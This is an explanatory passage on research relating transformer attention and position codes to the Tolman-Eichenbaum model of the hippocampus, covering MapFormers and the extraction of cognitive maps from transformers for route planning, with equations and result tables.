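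*Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation* (Whittington, Warren and Behrens, 2021) shows mathematically that a modified transformer closely resembles the Tolman-Eichenbaum machine, an existing model of the hippocampus. Both learn by predicting what an animal will see next as it moves around.

Suppose a walker sees a cat, goes north to a dog, east to a frog, south to a pig, and then west. The walker is back where it started, so it should see the cat again, even though it has never gone west from the pig before.

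| | Cat | Dog | Frog | Pig | ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last move | – | North | East | South | West |
| Position in the sequence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Position in space | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |

A transformer needs position codes because attention by itself ignores the order of its inputs. Ordinary position codes record the place in the sequence, so they give no sign that the fifth step returns to the first location. Whittington and colleagues instead update the code after each movement:

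e_(t+1) = σ(e_t W_a)

Here e_t is the current code, W_a is a set of learned weights for movement a, and σ is a simple function applied to each number. This has the same form as the path integration equation. The model then predicts the next observation by comparing the current code with all the earlier ones:

prediction = softmax(e_t Eᵀ / √d) X

E contains the earlier position codes, X contains what the walker saw at each position, and d is the length of a code. The model first applies learned weights to the codes and observations. The softmax turns the similarities into attention weights that add up to one. If the first code matches with a score of 4 and the other three score 0, the cat gets e⁴/(e⁴ + 3), or about 95% of the attention weight. Attention therefore retrieves what the walker saw the last time it was at its current position.

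The Tolman-Eichenbaum machine does nearly the same thing. It combines each observation with its position into a memory p, and stores the sum of pᵀp over all memories. Multiplying a query q by this sum gives

Σ (q · p) p

The model retrieves each memory in proportion to its similarity to the query, as in attention without the softmax. The match isn't exact, because the derivation covers only a single retrieval step without the model's usual nonlinear function, and assumes that training makes certain extra weights constant.

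The modified transformer also developed grid-like and band-like units in its position codes, and place-like units in the part that calculates attention. The place-like units follow fairly directly from the design, because a unit that responds when the current position matches one stored position is active mainly there. Grid-like units alone would be weak evidence, since they can depend heavily on designers' choices. Whittington and colleagues base their claim on the mathematics, and relate transformers to models of the hippocampus rather than directly to the brain.

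### Position codes that depend on the words

Many language models use rotary position codes, which rotate the vectors that attention compares. The angle of rotation grows steadily with each token, so the comparison takes into account how far apart two tokens are in the text. The angle depends only on a token's position, so "east" and "west" would be rotated by the same amount at the same point in the text.

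Rambaud, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *MapFormers*, let the rotation depend on the word:

angle = ω(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_t)

Each Δ is a movement the model has learned to associate with a token, and ω sets the scale. If every Δ is the same, the result is the ordinary rotary code. After training on walks through grids, opposite directions had opposite movements, and object names had movements close to zero. The model had to learn which tokens were directions, whereas the transformer of Whittington and colleagues has separate weights for each movement from the start. The model can also calculate the sums for a whole text at once, which makes training much faster.

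Rambaud and colleagues tested whether models could predict the contents of a square when they returned to it. A four-layer transformer with rotary position encodings was right 82% of the time on walks like those in training, and 68% of the time on walks twice as long through larger, emptier grids. A one-layer MapFormer scored 100% and 99% on the same two tests.

The advantage was much smaller on ordinary language. In 12-layer models trained on about 100 billion tokens of web text, the MapFormer had a perplexity of 18.79 and the rotary model 19.14, a difference of about 2%. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The MapFormer showed no clear improvement on a test of grammar. Its lower perplexity might have nothing to do with space, so it would be useful to test both models on written descriptions of walks.

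Another limitation of adding up movements is that it ignores their order. This is fine for "north" and "east", but turning left and then walking ten steps leads somewhere different from walking ten steps and then turning left. MapFormers can learn rules where order matters, but they then have to process the movements one at a time.

### Extracting a map for a planner

Dedieu, Lehrach and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning*, extracted a graph from a transformer and gave it to a standard route-finding program. They had trained the transformer on random walks through rooms of 15 by 20 squares with only four colours, so the same colour could appear in many places.

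The researchers' transformer replaces each hidden state with the nearest of 1,000 learned codes. They counted how often each code followed another after each action, and used the common transitions as the links of a graph. They then tested whether the graph could be used to find a shorter route between two places than the one the agent had walked.

| | Next colour correct | Found a shorter route | Length relative to the shortest route |
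|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 99.0% | 29.5% | 16.8 |
| Codes, trained to predict one step | 98.9% | 6.6% | 1.0 |
| Codes, trained to predict three steps | 99.1% | 99.6% | 1.0 |

The last column includes only the trips on which the model found a shorter route. All three models predicted the next colour almost perfectly, but the one trained to predict only one step ahead merged different places with similar neighbours, which created false shortcuts. Predicting three steps ahead forced the model to tell those places apart. The resulting graph also supported detours. When routes had to avoid a randomly chosen colour, the success rate stayed the same and the average route grew from 10.7 to 13.1 steps.

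The ordinary transformer's poor result is harder to interpret because the model didn't use the same planner. The researchers had it generate 100 random walks and looked for one that reached the goal. It might have done much better if they had grouped its hidden states into a graph and run the route-finding program on that graph.

After training on more than 5,000 smaller rooms, the transformer with codes could also map new rooms from a few random walks through each, without further training. A version trained on artificial text recovered the five hidden topics used to generate it. That suggests the method isn't limited to space, but the text was far simpler than ordinary language.

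### What a shared mechanism would imply

This resemblance to a model of the hippocampus comes from the architecture, so it doesn't show that a language model knows the layout of any place. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) compares only what the two systems do, such as retrieving context from partial cues, not their anatomy. The spatial ability of Whittington and colleagues' model also depends on position codes that follow movement, which ordinary language models don't have.

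The lack of a built-in mechanism for tracking location may make learning harder, but models can still learn a map. The taxi model trained on random walks and the small transformer trained on walks through grids both developed hidden states that track location, without position codes designed for that purpose.

In their family-tree experiments, Qin and colleagues found something closer to the Tolman-Eichenbaum machine in models trained on ordinary text. The models could find a person's slot from a name and a name from a slot, much as the machine can retrieve an observation from a place or a place from an observation. The language models mostly seemed to store linked facts, though, so there is evidence of a similar memory but little evidence of path integration.

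Researchers could test a language model for path integration by searching for a part of its hidden state that returns to its starting value after "north, east, south, west" but not after "north, east, south, south". They could then set that part to its value for a neighbouring square and check whether the model names the object in that square.

A language model could also use the same kind of memory for something other than space. Whittington and colleagues note that people with severe hippocampal damage can still talk and understand speech, and suggest that other brain areas may work similarly to the hippocampus. They propose that position codes for language should represent grammar.
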